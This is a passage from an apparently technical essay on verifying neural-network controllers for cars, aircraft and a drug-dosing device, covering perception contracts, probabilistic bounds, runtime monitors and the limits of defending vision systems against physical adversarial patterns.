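A theorem prover is well suited to the system lemma and a network verifier to the network lemma, but neither is well suited to the conversion lemma. Network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary computation in E and D, or quantities that are not continuous, such as the position of a switch. In a theorem prover, the user would have to write Ξ by hand in the network's units, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a suitable method for proving the conversion lemma the embedding gap.

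The largest networks that anyone has verified entirely inside a theorem prover have a few hundred neurons, so moving everything into the prover is not a solution. Researchers usually write the property separately for training, verification and the system proof, then judge by eye that the versions agree. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report discrepancies between the property used in training and the property verified, even for simple robustness. A property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in a verifier's input format.

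### The cross-wind car

The worked example in *Vehicle*, adapted from Boyer, Green and Moore (1990), is a car on a straight road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most δ. A network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity.

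Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive positions, v the velocity during the first move and w the wind speed. Then

- p₁ = p₀ + v + w
- p₂ = p₁ + (v + c) + (w + shift).

The first equation gives v + w = p₁ − p₀, so the velocity and the wind drop out of the second:

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + shift.

The controller has only the readings x = p₁ + e₁ and y = p₀ + e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are the sensor errors. Substituting them gives

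p₂ = (c + 2x − y) − 2e₁ + e₀ + shift.

The last three terms add up to at most 3δ + 1 in either direction. The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre if

|c + 2x − y| < 2 − 3δ

for all readings up to 3 + δ in size. With δ = 0.25, the limit is 1.25 and the readings go up to 3.25. These are the numbers in the published specification.

The expression 2x − y is the next reading the car would produce if it kept moving at the same rate, and the network's output c must cancel it to within the limit. For example, if x = 2 and y = 1, then 2x − y is 3, so c must be between −4.25 and −1.75. At δ = 2/3 the limit reaches zero, and no network can satisfy the condition. Even if a controller cancelled 2x − y exactly, the car could then end up at the road's edge, and with a larger δ it could leave the road.

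The system lemma follows by induction: if the last two positions were on the road, so is the next one, however long the drive.

### One specification, three uses

Daggitt and colleagues designed a language, also called Vehicle, to bridge the gap. The user writes Φ once, in physical units, together with the conversion E. For the car, E turns a reading x into (x + 4)/8, and D leaves the output unchanged. The compiler then produces three things.

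For training, it produces a loss function that measures how badly the network violates the property. This steers training towards the property but doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy it.

For verification, it rewrites Φ in the network's units. If a and b are the scaled readings, both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, the network must satisfy

2.75 < c + 16a − 8b < 5.25.

The compiler turns this into two searches for a violation, one for each side, and passes them to the network verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into physical units. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so Vehicle rejects a specification that contains a nonlinear term such as a squared speed.

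For the system proof, Vehicle produces a file in which the network is an unknown function with the property Φ, so the theorem prover never handles the weights. Vehicle also stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of the network file that Marabou verified, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

*Vehicle* covered only the theorem prover Agda. In August 2026, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, added three more and proved the cross-wind car safe for unlimited time in all four:

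| Theorem prover | How the network's property enters | Numbers | Link to the stored verification result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Result of a call to Vehicle | Rational | Yes |
| Rocq | Axiom | Real | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | Stated assumption | Real | No |
| Imandra | Axiom | Real | No |

None of these provers checks the network proof itself, so the user has to trust Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. Marabou can produce certificates, and researchers have built a checker for them in Imandra, but Vehicle doesn't use it yet.

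A file in the 2026 paper's appendix casts doubt on the paper's argument that the risk of a mismatch between Vehicle and the prover is low because the language is small. The Rocq version of the cross-wind specification, as printed, defines the conversion as x + 4/8, without the brackets in (x + 4)/8 that the Agda file includes. A reading of 2 therefore becomes 2.5 instead of 0.75. As a result, the axiom concerns network inputs between −2.75 and 3.75, while Marabou searched only those between 0.09 and 0.91. Rocq can't detect this mismatch because it treats the network as an unknown function.

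### A medical device

The main case study in the 2026 paper is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network receives the drug concentration in the patient's blood, along with temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the device gives.

The system proof uses the shape of the concentration curve. Each dose raises the concentration to a peak and then decays. If the time between doses is at least the time to the peak, everything left from earlier doses is already falling when a new dose arrives. The total can never exceed the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose, so the network has to keep that sum below the limit. The peak involves exponentials, which Marabou can't process, so the specification replaces them with fractions slightly above and below. Rocq proves that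 these fractions are valid bounds. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The proof takes about 1,200 lines, and Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first in a general-purpose theorem prover to cover unlimited time for a system with continuous motion and a neural controller.

In the files as printed, the network proof and the control proof conflict when the concentration is exactly 30, which is the limit. The theorem's premise covers concentrations up to and including 30. At 30, any positive dose would exceed the limit, so the premise requires a dose of zero. But the exported axioms require every dose to be greater than zero, and less than 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. The excess would be at most about 0.00004, which is negligible for a patient, but the contradiction would allow a prover to derive anything.

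### Neural controllers proved with KeYmaera X

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control rule already proved safe in KeYmaera X, such as the braking rule. A program uses that proof to derive a formula describing which commands the rule allows in each state. A verifier then searches for a state inside the invariant in which the network gives a forbidden command. If there is none, the safety proof also applies to the network, for an unlimited duration.

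These formulas usually contain products and squares, such as v²/2B in the braking rule, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV, a tool that encloses each curve between straight lines, passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier, and checks possible violations against the exact formula.

They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 neurons. They examined eight cases for an intruder in level flight, one for each previous advisory. Two were safe, and the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network reverses earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The analysis leaves out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

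Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the same approach to a car that follows another on a highway. They completed the control proof, but both of their networks failed the check. The first had 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. They trained the second with more emergency braking by the car ahead, and it had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs in which that car braked hard, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations that started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

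In a few of those simulations, the car crashed despite braking fully, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues also found that in the simulator's default settings, the "brake" action could make the car accelerate, because it lowered a target speed that might still be above the current speed. A theorem prover cannot detect either problem, since both are mismatches between the model and the simulator.

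In this line of work, KeYmaera X checks the control proof, NCubeV checks the network, and a theorem proved on paper connects the two results. The highway study also assumes that the surrounding software correctly turns the network's three outputs into an acceleration. Vehicle would automate the connection. Its language can already express nonlinear conditions, but the verifiers that can prove such conditions don't yet support the file format that Vehicle needs.

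### Where a perception contract would enter

None of these examples uses a camera. The highway network receives positions and speeds, and the aircraft networks receive relative height, vertical speed and the time to a near collision. In the medical device model, the network receives the exact concentration. The cross-wind car has an imperfect sensor, but the 0.25 bound on its error is an assumption.

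A perception contract would serve as that assumption. If a camera and a vision network supply the readings x and y, the system proof needs no change, because the error bound is the only fact about the sensor that it uses. Marabou can prove the controller network's property, but the vision network's conformance to the contract remains an unproved premise.

The derivation also shows that it would help if the contract limited how much the error changes between steps, as well as its size. The error terms −2e₁ + e₀ equal −e₁ − (e₁ − e₀), so if the contract limits each error to δ and the change between successive errors to η, the controller's limit becomes 2 − δ − η instead of 2 − 3δ. For a camera that is off by up to 0.7 units but whose error changes by at most 0.1 per step, the controller's limit is 1.2. With a bound on error size alone, the limit would be −0.1, making the proof impossible.

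Applying the three lemmas to the vision network itself fails at the conversion lemma. Vehicle needs a program for E, but here E would have to turn the true state and the conditions into pixels, which is what the camera does. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method is not easy to apply to computer vision, where correctness has no clear definition, and see it as complementing statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors. A camera model could replace E, but the proof would then also have to assume that the model matches the camera. The software between the lens and the network matters too. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms for a complete image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

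For a real camera, conformance therefore remains a premise of the theorem and should be stated explicitly. In Isabelle/HOL, Vehicle places the network's property among the stated assumptions, so every theorem that depends on the property includes it as an assumption. A global axiom is easier to overlook and more dangerous if it is false. For example, if an engineer adds the axiom that no error exceeds 0.25 and later enters a recorded image with an error of 0.3 as a fact, the prover can derive any statement.

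### A premise that holds with probability 0.95

Conformal prediction can supply the number in the contract, for instance with the region-by-region bounds in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025). Such a bound holds only with a chosen probability, say 0.95, but the provers above treat every premise as true. Entering the bound as an axiom would therefore produce a theorem that the car stays on the road, with no mention of the 5% risk that the bound fails.

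The sound approach keeps the probability out of the deduction. The prover establishes an implication about single runs: if the contract holds at every step of a run, the run is safe. Every run that satisfies the contract is then among the safe runs, so

Pr(the run is safe) ≥ Pr(the contract holds throughout the run) ≥ 0.95.

This last step takes one line on paper. A prover could also check it, since Rocq has extensive libraries for measure theory, the mathematics behind probability. The user would define a probability distribution over runs and prove the inequality for it. The statistics can be formalised too. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work in Coq, Rocq's former name, on formal guarantees of how well a trained network generalises to new data. But no prover can establish that future runs will resemble the calibration runs.

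The union bound adds up the risks of several uncertain premises. If a contract holds in 95% of runs and a wind limit holds in 99%, at least 94% of runs are safe. Ten premises that each hold in 95% of runs guarantee safety in only 50%. Multiplying the probabilities would give 60%, but that requires the premises to be independent.

As with the conformal bounds for reachable sets, the 0.95 has to refer to a whole run, not to each reading. If readings violate the contract independently at a fixed rate, however small, the chance that it holds over unlimited time is zero. Even when combined with a theorem for unlimited time, such a contract therefore gives a useful guarantee only for a limited period. With one violation per million readings and ten readings a second, the guarantee stays above 95% for about 83 minutes.

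These figures are lower bounds on safety, since a violated contract doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Engineers can raise them by proving more about the controller. If they prove that the network keeps |c + 2x − y| below 0.5, instead of 1.25, for readings up to 3.5, the theorem holds for sensor errors of up to 0.5. The contract then fails only when an error exceeds 0.5, which may be much rarer than an error above 0.25. It is therefore useful to leave δ as a symbol in the system proof and choose its value after calibration.

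Ma and colleagues combine deduction and probability in another way. They assume that their learned camera model can produce every image the real camera could record, and prove that the computed reachable set then contains every state the real system can reach. The probability in their result concerns only the choice of starting state, and they treat the camera assumption as certain. If that assumption failed in 5% of runs, the guaranteed share of safe runs would drop by up to five percentage points.

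## Checking the assumptions during operation

A perception contract relates the estimated state to the true state, but a machine in operation has only the estimate, so no program can test d̂ ≤ d + 3 on the road. If the car could measure the true distance d to an obstacle, the controller could use that measurement and ignore the camera. A runtime monitor has to check instead for conditions that tend to accompany a contract violation, such as bad weather, disagreement between several outputs, or a current image that differs from the training images. The link between these conditions and contract violations needs its own evidence.

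### Which true states fit the estimate

Given an estimate ŷ, an engineer can use the contract to compute the preimage M⁻¹(ŷ), the set of all true states in which the contract allows that estimate. For the lane contract |ŷ − 5y| ≤ 4.25, the true offset y lies between (ŷ − 4.25)/5 and (ŷ + 4.25)/5 if the contract holds. If the vision system reports 2 metres, the car is then between −0.45 and 1.25 metres from the centre. A report of 9 metres fits no position inside the lane, so either the vision system has violated the contract or the car has already left the lane.

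Such clear contradictions are rare, and a report of 0 is consistent with every position in the lane. This contract is as permissive as the controller allows, so its sets are too wide to be informative. Sets used during operation should reflect the errors the vision system actually makes.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a network to produce such sets. Their drone uses a camera to locate a landing pad with a printed marker. The network takes the pad's estimated position and the drone's state, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position. It also penalises large ones, since otherwise the network could avoid misses by returning an ellipsoid that covers the whole room. The 5,000 training examples come from flights in which a motion-capture system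 recorded the ground truth.

The drone switches off its motors only when the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 centimetres. Otherwise it flies to the near side of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed correctly in all 10 runs, but failed in 9 of 10 when it acted on its first estimate. Nothing guarantees that a later measurement will be better, so in principle the drone could keep measuring until its battery ran out.

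Most of the error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system, which also supplied the drone's own position. With the lag used in training, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the camera's buffer from one image to five, which increased the lag, the rate rose to 11.05%. The images themselves still looked normal, so a monitor that examined only the images would have missed the change. (The paper gives about 300 measurements per test, but one miss in 300 would already be 0.33%, so one of these figures must be imprecise.)

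### Acting on the riskiest state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses the set of possible states to change the controller's input:

1. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, learns from 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. Repeated queries with the same estimate return different states, which together approximate the preimage.
2. The program discards states outside the invariant and picks the riskiest of the rest.
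3. The controller receives the estimate that a perfect vision system would report in that state.

Suppose the camera reports an obstacle at 40 metres in fog, and the true distance could be anywhere from 33 to 42 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 33 metres. At 20 m/s the braking rule requires 36.0 metres, so the car brakes.

The accompanying theorem assumes conformance but not correctness. If the contract were also correct, the original controller would already be safe. The theorem also requires a measure of risk such that any command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. Distance to an obstacle works, because braking that is hard enough at 33 metres is also hard enough at 42. Distance from the lane's centre, which the paper gives as an example, fails because a sharp right turn that saves a car at the left edge may push a car near the right edge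 off the road. The theorem therefore doesn't cover steering when the possible states lie on both sides of the lane.

The researchers simulated a car following another vehicle on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception. With the real vision networks, only the 9 in clear weather were safe, because the researchers had deliberately chosen severe fog and rain for the other five kinds of weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. It worked in all 15 bad-weather cases with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

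In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the computed set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires 100%.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

A contract usually comes with conditions, such as daylight and visible markings, and a program can check some of these without the camera. Finding out which conditions matter is harder. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) use simulations to do this for the taxiing network TaxiNet. They describe the possible situations in Scenic, a programming language in which each variable has a probability distribution. In their program, the time is between 6 am and 6 pm, it rains a third of the time, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline, pointing up to 30° away from its direction.

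Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by whether the aircraft stayed near the centreline shortly afterwards. They looked five time steps ahead because an alarm must come early enough for another controller to act. They then trained a decision tree to predict the label from quantities available in operation. They advise against using the camera image or the network's output as inputs, since a monitor should depend on more reliable data than the component it checks.

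The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the network. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often drifted off the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the line. A second tree, which also received information about skid marks, raised an alarm after ten time steps on a marked stretch and returned control to TaxiNet afterwards. The results are example runs without error rates, but they show that such a monitor can fail when its inputs omit a cause of error, as the first tree's inputs omitted skid marks.

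In their work on runway detection, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three kinds of monitor that researchers often confuse:

| Monitor | What it checks in their landing system | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Position and attitude from other sensors, against the approach cone | Fog, blur or noise in the image |
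| Out of distribution | Brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in the image | Images that look ordinary but cause an error |
| Out of model scope | Values inside the network, against the ranges recorded for correct detections | Errors that produce ordinary internal values |

The monitors run in this order, and the first two can reject an image before the network processes it. If the limit on each of the four image properties excludes the most extreme 1% of training images, the second monitor rejects up to 4% of ordinary images. Writing down the domain was useful even before any flight, because Dario and colleagues could then compare the training images with their approach cone. Only 7,868 of 12,212 lay inside it, and they removed the rest.

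### Checking runway corners against each other

Some outputs constrain one another. A runway has four corners, and their image positions make eight numbers, but the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. Two numbers are left over, and they can expose a mistake. GPS receivers use the same idea, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to find a faulty satellite signal. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapt it to a camera:

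1. A network estimates each corner's position in the image, together with a standard deviation for its error.
2. An optimiser finds the pose that fits all the corners best, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. The program calculates where the corners would appear from that pose, and compares these points with the network's estimates.
4. It divides each difference by its standard deviation, then squares and adds the results. (A correction accounts for the fact that the pose was fitted to the same corners.) If the sum is too large, it rejects the measurement.

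If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It then exceeds a threshold c with probability e^(−c/2), so c = 9.2 gives one false alarm in 100 images. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round and would reject the consistent measurements. The text describes it correctly.)

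In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fits two correct corners and two that are this far off, so the sum was far too large. Valentin and colleagues then introduced the same mistake into their validation images, and the sums were clearly separate from those of normal images. They did not report on smaller mistakes, which are harder to detect.

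The threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only if the standard deviations are accurate. The researchers found theirs slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that increase, the sum is 1.44 times as large as it should be, and a threshold meant for 1% false alarms produces about 4%.

The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. If all four corners shift 10 pixels to the right, the image almost perfectly matches what an aircraft pointing slightly further left would see. A parallel runway of the same size also passes, because its corners are consistent with each other. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. A compass or an inertial sensor could reveal the false heading, and a GPS position could reveal the wrong runway.

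### Wider margins on unfamiliar images

A monitor doesn't have to choose between accepting an image and rejecting it. *ATOM-CBF* starts from the measurement-robust barrier function and replaces its fixed error bound ε with

ε = φ × U,

where U is a score for how unfamiliar the current image is and φ is the largest ratio of error to score in a calibration set. (The method computes φ for each state variable and combines the results.) If the score triples, the assumed error triples too, and the filter keeps the robot further from obstacles. One way to get U is to train five copies of the network from different random starts and measure how much they disagree. Another, called SCOD, needs only one network and compares its sensitivity to the new image with its sensitivity to the training data.

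The researchers trained a simulated car to detect small round obstacles with lidar and tested it on large squares, triangles and stars. Each result comes from 1,000 runs:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with five networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In simulations of a four-legged robot with a camera, an unfamiliar obstacle in fog-like light raised the ordinary filter's collision rate from 2% to 97%. Neither version of ATOM-CBF had any collisions in 100 runs. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test did not measure how often it would have been stuck.

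A car can avoid collisions even when the error bound fails. With SCOD, the assumed interval contained the true distance to the obstacle in only 21% of cases and the true angle in 54%. The car stayed safe because the errors happened to be harmless or the extra margin was enough anyway, and the barrier-function theorem doesn't apply to such runs. The calibration also leaves out images with unusual scores, and including them cut the share of runs that reached the goal from 96.1% to 28.3%. But some of these images have a very low score and a noticeable error, which means the network is confident and wrong, and a safety margin most needs to cover such cases.

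### One monitor for many requirements

Operators may change the requirements after the monitor is finished, for example by demanding a clear road for the last 1.6 seconds instead of the last 0.4. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, build a monitor that covers a family of temporal formulas. It works with each requirement's margin, which is positive if the requirement holds, negative if it fails, and larger the further the requirement is from failing.

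The family consists of formulas built from blocks joined by "and" and "or". A typical block is "the clearance was sufficient at every one of the last four steps". With seven quantities, five time periods and a choice of "always" or "at least once", there are 70 blocks. A network predicts the margin of each block from a short series of images. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "A or B" is the larger. Neither operation can enlarge an error, so if every block's margin is wrong by at most q, so is every formula's, and one conformal bound on the largest error among the blocks covers the whole family. If a formula's predicted margin minus the bound is still positive, the monitor certifies the step as safe.

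A simpler version predicts only the seven current margins and stores them to evaluate longer periods. In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, its bound was tighter than the 70-block version's for a period of one step (0.21 against 0.33) but four times as wide for 16 steps (2.25 against 0.56). These bounds come from recalibrating for each formula, which needs no new data. A single bound for the whole family is at least as wide.

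Hoxha and colleagues also tested both versions on recorded traffic from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. The images were small overhead drawings made from the vehicles' recorded positions. These drawings are much easier to interpret than pictures from a car's camera.

### False alarms and missed violations

The Waymo results include one safety requirement that held in 96% of time steps. In 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, that means 9,600 safe steps and 400 unsafe ones. Every step that the monitor doesn't certify counts as an alarm here. The published rates then give:

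| Monitor and calibration | Unsafe steps certified as safe | Safe steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70 blocks, bound holds at 90% of random steps | 128 (32%) | 1,230 (13%) |
| Seven current margins, bound holds at 90% of random steps | 42 (10%) | 2,450 (26%) |
| Separate bound for each quantity and step, risks added up | 8 (2%) | 6,560 (68%) |
| 70 blocks, bound holds throughout 90% of runs | 0 | 4,400 (46%) |

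The monitor in the top row meets its 90% guarantee even though it passes a third of the unsafe steps. The guarantee allows a wrong bound at 10% of all steps, and only 4% of steps are unsafe, so the guarantee could hold even if the monitor passed every unsafe step. Judging a monitor therefore requires a separate error rate for unsafe cases.

Moving from the top row to the seven-margin version adds about 14 false alarms for each additional violation caught. Calibrating on whole runs catches the remaining 42 violations but adds about 46 false alarms for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. If the car only slows down a little, 46 false alarms may be acceptable for one avoided violation, but 46 emergency stops on a motorway would probably cause more crashes than they prevent. The third row is a poor choice in any case, because calibrating on whole runs gives fewer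 false alarms and fewer missed violations.

Torfah and colleagues weight the learning program to err towards false alarms, but they warn that people start to disregard a monitor that raises too many. An engineer should also count events as well as steps, because steps are not independent. A hundred missed steps may be one unbroken, dangerous event or a hundred scattered lapses that each last a tenth of a second.

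### What the fallback must guarantee

An alarm makes the machine safe only if the response to it is safe. Torfah and colleagues use an arrangement called Simplex, in which a decision module switches from a capable but unproven controller to a simple, verified one. The fallback controller has to satisfy three conditions:

- It keeps the machine safe from every state in which a switch can happen.
- It doesn't depend on the camera that caused the alarm.
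- It still works after the delay between the failure and the switch.

For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, full braking meets the first two, as the proof of the braking rule shows. The proof has to account for the monitor's delay. Suppose the monitor needs ten images, or one second, to recognise a failure, and the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime. At 20 m/s, the car then covers 21 metres before it brakes and another 40.3 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The obstacle must be more than 61.3 metres away when the failure begins, compared with 36.0 metres if the controller could react within a tenth of a second. With a slow monitor, the car therefore has to keep a larger distance even when nothing is wrong.

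Stopping is not always safe, however. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) point out that a car at high speed on a motorway may be unable to reach a safe state immediately, and that a fully automated car has no driver to take over. Such a car needs a fallback that can still perceive the lane and keep driving, for example to the hard shoulder. An aircraft on approach can climb away and try again, but only if it starts the climb high enough. A drone needs a position estimate to hover after an alarm.

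A human fallback needs the same scrutiny. In the TaxiNet simulations, a simple program simulated the person taking over and steering the aircraft back to the centreline. A real pilot may first have to notice the alarm and work out what is happening, so the delay should include that time.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign, carry a printed patch designed to confuse a detector, or project a pattern of light onto a sign or the road. Projected light leaves no trace once the projector is off.

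Bounds calibrated on ordinary images give no protection against an attacker, who searches for an image that causes a large error rather than drawing one from the calibration distribution. Suppose only one image in a billion would make the detector miss a stop sign. In ordinary traffic this hardly matters, but an attacker who finds a pattern with that effect can put it on the sign as a sticker and present it to every passing car. The error also persists from one image to the next because the sticker stays on the sign, so allowing for a few missed detections doesn't help.

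Monitors that detect unfamiliar images can also miss adversarial ones. Dario and colleagues classify adversarial images as errors inside the training distribution, because the changes can be imperceptible to people and leave the image's general properties normal. A monitor of the network's internal values is more likely to detect them, but an attacker who knows how the monitor works can search for a pattern that deceives the network without triggering the monitor.

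When network verification proves a property for a set of images, the property holds for every image in the set, including any chosen by an adversary. The usual sets allow a small change to every pixel, but a sticker changes a few pixels completely. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which studies stickers along the edges of traffic signs, notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones because the effect has to survive the camera's limitations. A proof against stickers would have to cover every combination of colours for the pixels under the sticker. For a patch of 12 × 12 pixels on a sign 40 pixels wide, 432 colour values can vary, and the patch has 841 possible positions. VNN-COMP 2026 produced no proofs for traffic signs even under ordinary perturbations.

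Attacks need separate testing on real cars, because an attacker usually doesn't have the manufacturer's network. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents the first large-scale test of published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial vehicles, concentrating on attacks that make a sign undetectable. Only three earlier attacks of this kind had worked physically against a system they were not designed for. They involved only two types of sign, and one succeeded against a commercial car. The new tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, so they have little bearing on attacks that use projected light, which is most visible in the dark.

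A pattern doesn't have to be sophisticated to cause harm. Ordinary reflective strips kept the Mazda in the IIHS tests from slowing down for a person, and an attacker could use them deliberately.

A printed pattern that hides a vehicle from a camera normally doesn't change the vehicle's shape, so an independent sensor such as lidar still measures the distance to it. Aslam and colleagues use this in a monitor that compares the objects found by a camera network with those found by a lidar network. The monitor checks only a region around the car that depends on the car's speed and steering, and raises an alarm if the two lists of objects differ by more than set thresholds. They tested it with a model car in a laboratory.

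A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. For braking, the car can use the shorter of the two distances, so that an attacker has to corrupt both measurements to cause a collision. But a phantom object in either sensor's data then makes the car brake, which an attacker could also exploit. If both sensors miss an object, their lists agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail together. If each misses an obstacle once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000. Dense fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time, and the figure may then be closer to one in 100. Lidar also can't replace the camera for information that exists only as colour or print, such as the state of a traffic light or the number on a speed limit sign. For a permanent sign, an up-to-date map can serve as the independent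 source.
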